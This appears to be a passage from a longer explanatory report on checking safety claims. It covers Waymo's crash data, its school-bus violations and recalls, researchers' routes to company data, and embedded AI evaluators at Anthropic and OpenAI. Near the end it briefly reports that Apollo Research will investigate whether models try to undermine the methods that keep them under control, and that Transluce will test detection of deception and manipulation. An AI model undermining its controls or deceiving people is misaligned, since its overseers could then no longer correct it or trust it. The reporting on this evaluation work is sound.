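The evidence for Waymo's claim is much stronger than the evidence for Tesla's multiples, which nobody can fully check without data that only Tesla holds. Waymo publishes its driverless miles and a list of its crashes, and researchers at the insurers' institute, IIHS, also found a low crash rate when they reviewed the federal crash reports themselves. But Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses more than two dozen times, and those incidents did not affect the crash rate because the cars didn't hit anything.

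### What Waymo publishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It compares its crashes with a baseline for human drivers on surface streets in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
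|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At these rates, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about 182. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

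Anyone can download the data behind these figures. One file lists each crash with its federal report number and the categories Waymo put it in, so an outsider can look up the same crash in NHTSA's file and check the classification. It also gives the day and location of each crash, which NHTSA leaves out. Another file divides the cities into small map cells and gives human crashes, human miles and Waymo's miles for each cell. Release notes describe changes in data and method, which helps a reader tell whether a better figure comes from safer driving or from one of those changes.

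Waymo uses the map cells to weight the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. People generally crash more often in dense districts, so a fleet that drives mostly in such districts is compared with a higher human crash rate. The weighting is reasonable, and an outsider can repeat it.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is the least certain of the headline figures. Waymo had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99% because of chance alone. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the case as "unknown" until it has the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

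Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, although it has to report some of them to NHTSA. The earlier example, in which a driver swerves around a braking taxi and hits a cyclist, would not be counted. This exclusion is fair to both Waymo and human drivers, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either, but it leaves out one of the ways bad driving can hurt people.

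### The RAVE checklist

Waymo designed its comparison to follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a 2025 list of problems in comparing automated cars' crash rates with human drivers' and ways to deal with them. Its main advice is to make the two rates as comparable as the data allow, including by accounting for crashes that people don't report.

The checklist also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, and Waymo quotes the checklist's example. One system drives a million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for people. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

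Researchers from Waymo and IIHS wrote the checklist with others, and it is on its way to becoming an international standard. The company and its most prominent outside checker therefore start from similar ideas about method, though this doesn't make the advice wrong. The checklist covers only crash rates, so a study could follow all of it and contain nothing about a car that blocks an ambulance.

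### IIHS reads the crash reports

Waymo must report scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports one at a time. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or had a person driving, along with two whose narratives were unusable. This left 736 crashes.

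For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough on its own. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any cases still in dispute. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and included all 159 to avoid understating the automated cars' crash rate.

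Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes. Of those 89, 64 happened with no driver aboard, over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles. That figure excludes interstates and freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

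| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

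The Austin figure means very little because it comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% lower instead of 4% higher. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far there, and by its own count has 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The overall result holds up well. Phoenix and Los Angeles count most in the human total because people drive the most there, while Waymo did a third of its driving in San Francisco. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles changes the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate only from 68% to 67%. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor, and they would have to be wrong about roughly 139 of them for Waymo's rate to reach the human rate. Across all companies, 16% of the rejected crashes had some police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo and all of those crashes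 are counted, its rate is still 44% below the human rate.

Some of the detailed results are weaker. Waymo's cars collided with three cyclists, a slightly higher rate per mile than for human drivers, but three collisions are too few to show a difference. Waymo's later, larger data set has nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but chance could explain that.

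San Francisco is the one place where the two analyses clearly disagree. It is Waymo's worst large city in the IIHS study and its best in the company's own figures, which show 90% fewer injury crashes there. Most of the disagreement comes from the baseline, the crash rate each analysis uses for human drivers. IIHS puts it at 1.27 police-recorded injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts it at 6.71, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because the federal government publishes mileage that way, while Waymo's cars then drove roughly within the city. People probably crash more often in the city than in its suburbs, so the IIHS baseline is probably too low. An independent baseline for the city alone would show how accurate Waymo's 90% figure is.

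### What still depended on Waymo

IIHS took Waymo's mileage from a paper by the company's researchers. For a mileage error to explain Waymo's whole advantage, the company would have to have driven fewer than 16 million miles and reported 50 million. An error that large is hard to believe, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. The narratives also came from the companies. Nearly all contained redactions, and a few were completely redacted.

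No other company's crash rate could be calculated, because none published the number of miles its cars had driven. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS criteria, nearly two-thirds of Waymo's number, but its crash rate could have been far above Waymo's or below it. Waymo's good result is not evidence that Zoox or Tesla is safe or unsafe.

Teoh and colleagues also doubt that anyone can keep reviewing each crash by hand as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

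### What the sceptics dispute

A lower rate per mile doesn't settle David Zipper's question of whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. In the earlier airport example, the person had 3.6 crashes per million trips, while the robotaxi avoided highways and drove 12 city miles. If the robotaxi crashes 68% less often than people on city streets, it will have

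$$12 \times 0.32 = 3.84 \text{ crashes per million trips}$$

which is slightly worse than the person. On a trip that people would also make on city streets, the robotaxi keeps its whole advantage.

Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that IIHS counted. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it has 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger. That is still 37% below the human rate, and human taxi drivers also drive some miles without passengers. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles are driven with passengers, so Zipper's question remains unanswered.

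Empty cars also have fewer people in them to injure, which could lower Waymo's injury rate. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not there is a passenger. Its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, which suggests that empty seats explain little of the reduction in injuries.

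Waymo's answer to the worry that robotaxis will add traffic is less convincing. It claims that crashes would rise only if its cars increased total driving by more than 80%. But whether crashes rise depends on how many human miles each robotaxi mile replaces, which the 80% threshold doesn't account for. A car with an 82% lower crash rate could drive 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes rose. If it replaced no human driving, every mile would add some risk.

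Waymo's cars are newer than average, as Koopman has objected, but insurance data suggest that this makes little difference to the comparison with human drivers. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models. It had 92% and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, respectively.

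Koopman's point about deaths is harder to answer because Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still short of his rough minimum of 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result and publishes no separate death rate. At the national rate used earlier, human drivers would be in only about five fatal crashes over the same distance.

Koopman argues that a good average can conceal a specific dangerous behaviour. Waymo comes close to denying this when it says that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people face. Waymo's reasoning works for situations in which failure usually causes a crash, but not for a stopped school bus, which a car can illegally pass without hitting anyone.

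### School buses in Austin

Austin's school district (Austin ISD) could count illegal passes of its buses without help from Waymo. According to School Transportation News, it installed cameras on all 519 buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 illegal passes by the company's cars between the start of the school year and 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week.

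In its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars have a feature meant to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After a car had stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way and drove it on while the bus's lights were still flashing. A crash rate pooled over several years of software could not have revealed this fault.

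NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. It had only this incident to go on, but it sensibly reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before, and this proved correct.

Waymo wrote to reassure the Austin school district on 5 November and installed a fix between that day and 17 November. The district then recorded five more cases, by 20 November, in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would pause driving and whether it planned a recall.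 Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but said its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo and the district, which reported 19 cases, were counting different things, and some of the district's cases may have come too late for Waymo's list. But if any of the district's other cases had a different cause, fixing this fault would not have prevented them.

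Austin officials knew of at least three cases of Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses after the fix was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). The school district had documented 23 passes when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). Koopman concluded that the recall had not completely fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

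At least one later pass happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus one January morning. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the August software would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

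The fix may still have helped. The district counted four more illegal passes between 20 November and 23 January, or roughly 0.7 a week after allowing for about three weeks of holidays. That is about half the earlier rate, though four is a small number. Another pass followed on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA has had much longer to collect later incidents from a growing fleet, so this doesn't necessarily mean the fix made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's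 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency also withheld the total number of incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and violations that nobody catches don't lead to citations.

### Emergency crews and closed roads

In July 2026 NHTSA said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine usually hits nothing, so there is no crash to report. Any injury would be to someone waiting for help elsewhere. In response to concerns about its cars stopping unexpectedly, Waymo says its figures include collisions with a stopped Waymo. Those figures don't measure delays to emergency crews, which only fire departments and ambulance dispatchers are well placed to record.

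Police ran into related problems on California's freeways. In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

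Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for cars that don't stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo described them as standard steps in its approach to safety. It said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, for which it was still developing a remedy.

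Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Another 2026 recall covered cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it (NHTSA). These situations are unusual, so a car that handles them badly can still have an excellent crash rate.

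### Why encounters are the right denominator

Reuters reported that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses 25 times, 19 times in Austin and six in Atlanta. If every pass had injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 207, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Because 25 injured children would change the injury crash rate so little, it is the wrong measure for judging whether the cars stop for school buses.

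Counting passes per mile isn't much better, because the number of school buses on the road changes. Here is an invented fleet before and after a software fix:

| | Autumn, before the fix | Summer, after the fix, with more cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 10 million | 60 million |
| Stopped school buses encountered | 4,000 | 600 |
| Buses passed illegally | 40 | 12 |
| Passes per million miles | 4 | 0.2 |
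| Passes per 100 buses | 1 | 2 |

The developer could announce a 95% drop in passes per mile even though its cars had become twice as likely to pass a bus when they encountered one. The number of passes would rise sharply when school started again.

An encounter rate also allows a fair comparison with human drivers. If human drivers in the same city pass one stopped bus in 50, this fleet was better than they were before the fix and equal to them afterwards. Waymo's safety board looked at the rate at which human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying a rise in the fleet's own rate. The recall report gives neither rate. The Austin district's letter lists the violations but not how many times a Waymo stopped and waited.

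Beating human drivers still wouldn't make the fault acceptable. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year at Waymo's injury rate and has 67 injury crashes where human drivers would have 377. It also passes 400 stopped school buses, and one of those passes injures a child. That makes 68 injury crashes, still 82% below the human total. But a fix that makes the cars wait for stopped buses would prevent the child's injury and keep the rest of the benefit, so nobody has to choose between this fleet and human drivers.

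Taking the cars off the road is different, because people would then drive many of those miles. Waymo averaged about 260,000 miles a week in Austin from January 2025 to June 2026. If a quarter of those miles fell within the hours the school district wanted closed, and people had driven them instead and crashed at the human rate Waymo uses as its baseline, the pause would have caused about one extra injury crash every five or six weeks. In that time, at 1.5 a week, the cars would have passed about eight school buses. On this rough estimate, the pause would have reduced injuries only if at least one pass in eight hurt somebody. That is a reasonable argument for refusing the pause, but not for a slow or incomplete fix. The estimate also does not account for severity, and a child hit by a car is likely to be hurt worse than the average person in an injury crash.

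Counting encounters also makes it much quicker to check whether a fix has worked. If the cars used to pass one bus in 100, then 300 encounters in a row without a pass would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The invented fleet encountered 4,000 stopped buses in an autumn, so it would reach 300 in about a week. The cameras on Austin's buses could probably supply the count if someone reviewed the footage of cars that stopped as well as cars that didn't.

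## How outside researchers get the data

Austin's school district could count illegal passes because it had its own cameras, and outsiders can check Waymo's crash rate because the company chooses to publish its mileage. Most people who want to test a safety claim have no such recordings, and the developer publishes much less than Waymo does. They can use a legal right to data, accept what the company offers, analyse records that its customers hold, test the product without permission, or work inside the company under an agreement.

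### A legal right to internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data from services with over 45 million users in the EU. It covered about 25 services by September 2026, and ChatGPT was one of the latest additions. Regulators classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

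Researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on its platform, such as public posts, and to a regulator for internal data, such as records of which content the platform flagged as harmful. In its guidance *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

According to the European Commission, researchers applying for internal data must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose who is funding the project. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or a company's efforts to reduce one. Under European Commission guidance (2025), applicants may request only necessary and proportionate data, and must commit to publishing their results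 free of charge.

The regulator in the researcher's country can help with the application, but the regulator in the country where the company is based, which is Ireland for most of these companies, makes the decision. Once that regulator sends the request, the company has 15 days under Article 40 to ask for changes. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create a serious risk to security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The regulator rules on the objection.

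On paper these are the best terms any outsider has, because a public official decides on applications and the company cannot veto publication. But national regulators had approved none by mid-September 2026, according to Weller. They began assessing applications on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking community. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that they had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

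Some of the delay is probably because the process is new, but other obstacles will last. Regulators question applicants over several rounds, and a study of five platforms needs five applications. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these superficial, so researchers have to guess what data exists before they can request it. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that the DSA never defines "data". Companies can therefore take the word to mean ready-made, aggregated tables, which would be useless to someone who needs to check individual cases against another list.

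For a chatbot, a successful application could give researchers the number of conversations that showed a certain problem and the total number of conversations, which are the two numbers needed to calculate a failure rate. But OpenAI could argue that the right to data covers only conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, because of its status as a search engine. Journalists and independent testers can't apply.

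Regulators can also demand data for themselves under Article 40, as van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the article also requires.

### Data the company chooses to supply

Company-supplied data usually arrives faster, but the company decides what to include and when to stop providing it. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data feed for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' ability to produce it.

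Data that companies supply can also be wrong in ways that researchers can't see. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a data set on the links people shared and viewed, through a partnership called Social Science One. The US figures should have covered all American users, but the New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) that they covered only about half, those whose activity on political pages made their political leanings clear.

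Leaving a group of users out of a data set can change a study's result even if every remaining number is correct. Suppose politically active users see 30 misleading links a month and everyone else sees 10. If the groups are the same size, the true average is 20, but a data set with only the politically active users gives an average of 30. A researcher using it would overestimate the average by 50%, and a larger sample from the same source wouldn't fix the error.

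Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the researchers' data set with a report Facebook published in August 2021 on the most widely viewed content in the United States. The figures didn't match. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical mistake, and there is no good evidence that it was anything else. But researchers had been using the data set for more than a year, and the discovery depended on Facebook publishing a second set of figures for an unrelated reason.

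Outside researchers still depend on a company for data when they work closely with its staff. For a set of studies of the 2020 US election, Meta's staff worked with outside academics, who had final say over the papers' content. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" in a 2023 *Science* article of that name. The academics could request only the data they knew about, and Meta's employees were the ones who knew what existed.

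### Records that customers hold

Hospitals can learn which patients fell ill without a software company's help, so researchers at the University of Michigan were able to test Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is a large supplier of electronic health records, and hundreds of US hospitals were using the program.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the program's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the program would have flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis:

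$$\frac{843}{2{,}552} \approx 33\% \text{ of sepsis cases flagged} \qquad \frac{843}{6{,}971} \approx 12\% \text{ of alerts correct}$$

Epic's documents used a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

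Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning hospitals do before they use the program. Choosing another threshold would change the number of alerts and the share of cases caught, but it can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

Timing is a better explanation. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports several AUCs for the same program at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, which is a test for infection. Doctors who order one already suspect infection. Much of the program's apparent predictive ability came from detecting that doctors had begun to act. Both the high and low figures can be correct, but only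 the low one measures whether the program gives useful warning.

Epic released an overhauled version in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the program on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures describe the older version, but they show how much researchers can learn from a customer's own records.

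The hospital decided whether to run the study, and its researchers could publish the result. US rules from 2020 largely prevent suppliers of health-records software from stopping customers from discussing safety problems, but in another industry a supplier's contract might forbid publication. One hospital's patients may also differ from another's, and customers can check only the outcomes they record. A business that uses an AI agent for bookkeeping could similarly compare the agent's entries with later corrections. There is no such record of what happens after somebody asks a chatbot for medical advice at home.

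### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot and publish the answers. No one has to approve the study in advance, but the company can end it by closing the account. Testers can't see how often ordinary users run into the same failures.

Account bans have stopped research projects. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising with a browser add-on that volunteers had installed. Facebook said a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required it to protect privacy, but an FTC official publicly replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest. Later the company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its image generator would reproduce film stills.

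Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two promises to people who test their products in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The legal promise is not to sue these testers, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The technical promise is harder to keep because someone testing whether a chatbot will help build a weapon looks much like someone who wants to build one. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve testers in advance, or giving banned testers an independent appeal.

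More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting protection for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, but that protection still depends mostly on company policy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety testers from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because their main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking. That policy may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias rather than security, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise of protection that AI companies can choose to adopt. Congress does not appear to have passed a general protection.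 Without one, researchers who report AI flaws can risk lawsuits or closed accounts, even if the reporting channel is good.

### Assessors inside the company

Testing a finished model from outside also misses what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with an account can't see. Apollo tests AI models for companies and has an interest in more access, but it is right about the limits of testing through an outside account.

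In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. The six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

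METR's first big assessment of Anthropic this autumn suggests how much redactions can matter. The work began in August, before the new arrangement, and METR had only limited access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

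Readers have little way to choose between those numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold material that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

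METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report that outsiders could not have found without it. The public version, published in August, said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

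The public statement was accurate, but it made a close judgment sound certain. That mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

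OpenAI began with narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The investigation will include training and the models OpenAI's own employees use. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception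 and manipulation. Neither project aims to recheck the count of failures among ordinary ChatGPT users, so neither will confirm or refute a claim about how rare those failures are.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. It is fair to criticise OpenAI for giving less access than Altman promised. But with a narrow scope, unlike a broad one, readers can tell in advance what the assessors should report on, and notice if they don't.

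The more basic objection is that a company chooses its assessors and can dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before METR published its November reviews, in which it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. This is evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic, but the disagreement did the company little harm. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor finds something that would delay a profitable model.

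### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

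The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

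Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can tell an evaluator something important and break a confidentiality rule by doing so. To judge whether the dismissals were retaliation, which OpenAI denies, an outsider would need the messages, the rules in force at the time, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell assessors less, regardless of who is right. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots have a section on discussions with employees. A useful rule would let staff answer any question within the assessor's scope without fear of discipline, and make the assessor responsible for keeping the answers confidential.

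### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Companies have real reasons to withhold some data. Chat logs can contain medical and legal secrets, and removing names often doesn't hide who wrote the messages. Releasing data could also reveal training details to competitors, or working methods for getting around safeguards to criminals. But companies can use these reasons as excuses. Weller noted that platforms told EU lawmakers their data was too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling such data to customers.

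A secure room lets an outsider examine records without taking them away. The researcher works on a computer that the data holder controls, with no internet connection, and someone checks every table before it leaves the room. This protects users' privacy fairly well and is the only practical way to study questions that need human judgement, such as whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous.

For simple counts, researchers don't have to see the records. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying patient records in England, gives researchers dummy data to write and test their programs with. The system then runs the programs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of what ran, so others can see whether someone tried twenty analyses and reported only one.

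The same method could settle one of the disputes over US crash reports. NHTSA says it can't give states the details they need to match police records with company reports. But NHTSA could run a state's matching program on the full company reports and return only the number of police-recorded crashes missing from them.

Even a count can reveal something about one person. If 41 users in a town had a certain conversation and a second query that leaves out one known user gives 40, the researcher has learned that this user had it. One defence is to add random noise to every answer. In a common version, called the Laplace mechanism, the data holder chooses a privacy setting, $\varepsilon$, and a lower value gives more protection. If each person can change the count by at most one, the standard deviation of the noise is

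$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Laplace noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 14, and the reported count falls within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. This would hardly affect a count of 5,000 failures but would make a count of 10 useless. Adding noise therefore works poorly for rare, serious failures, which an approved person should examine individually in a secure room.

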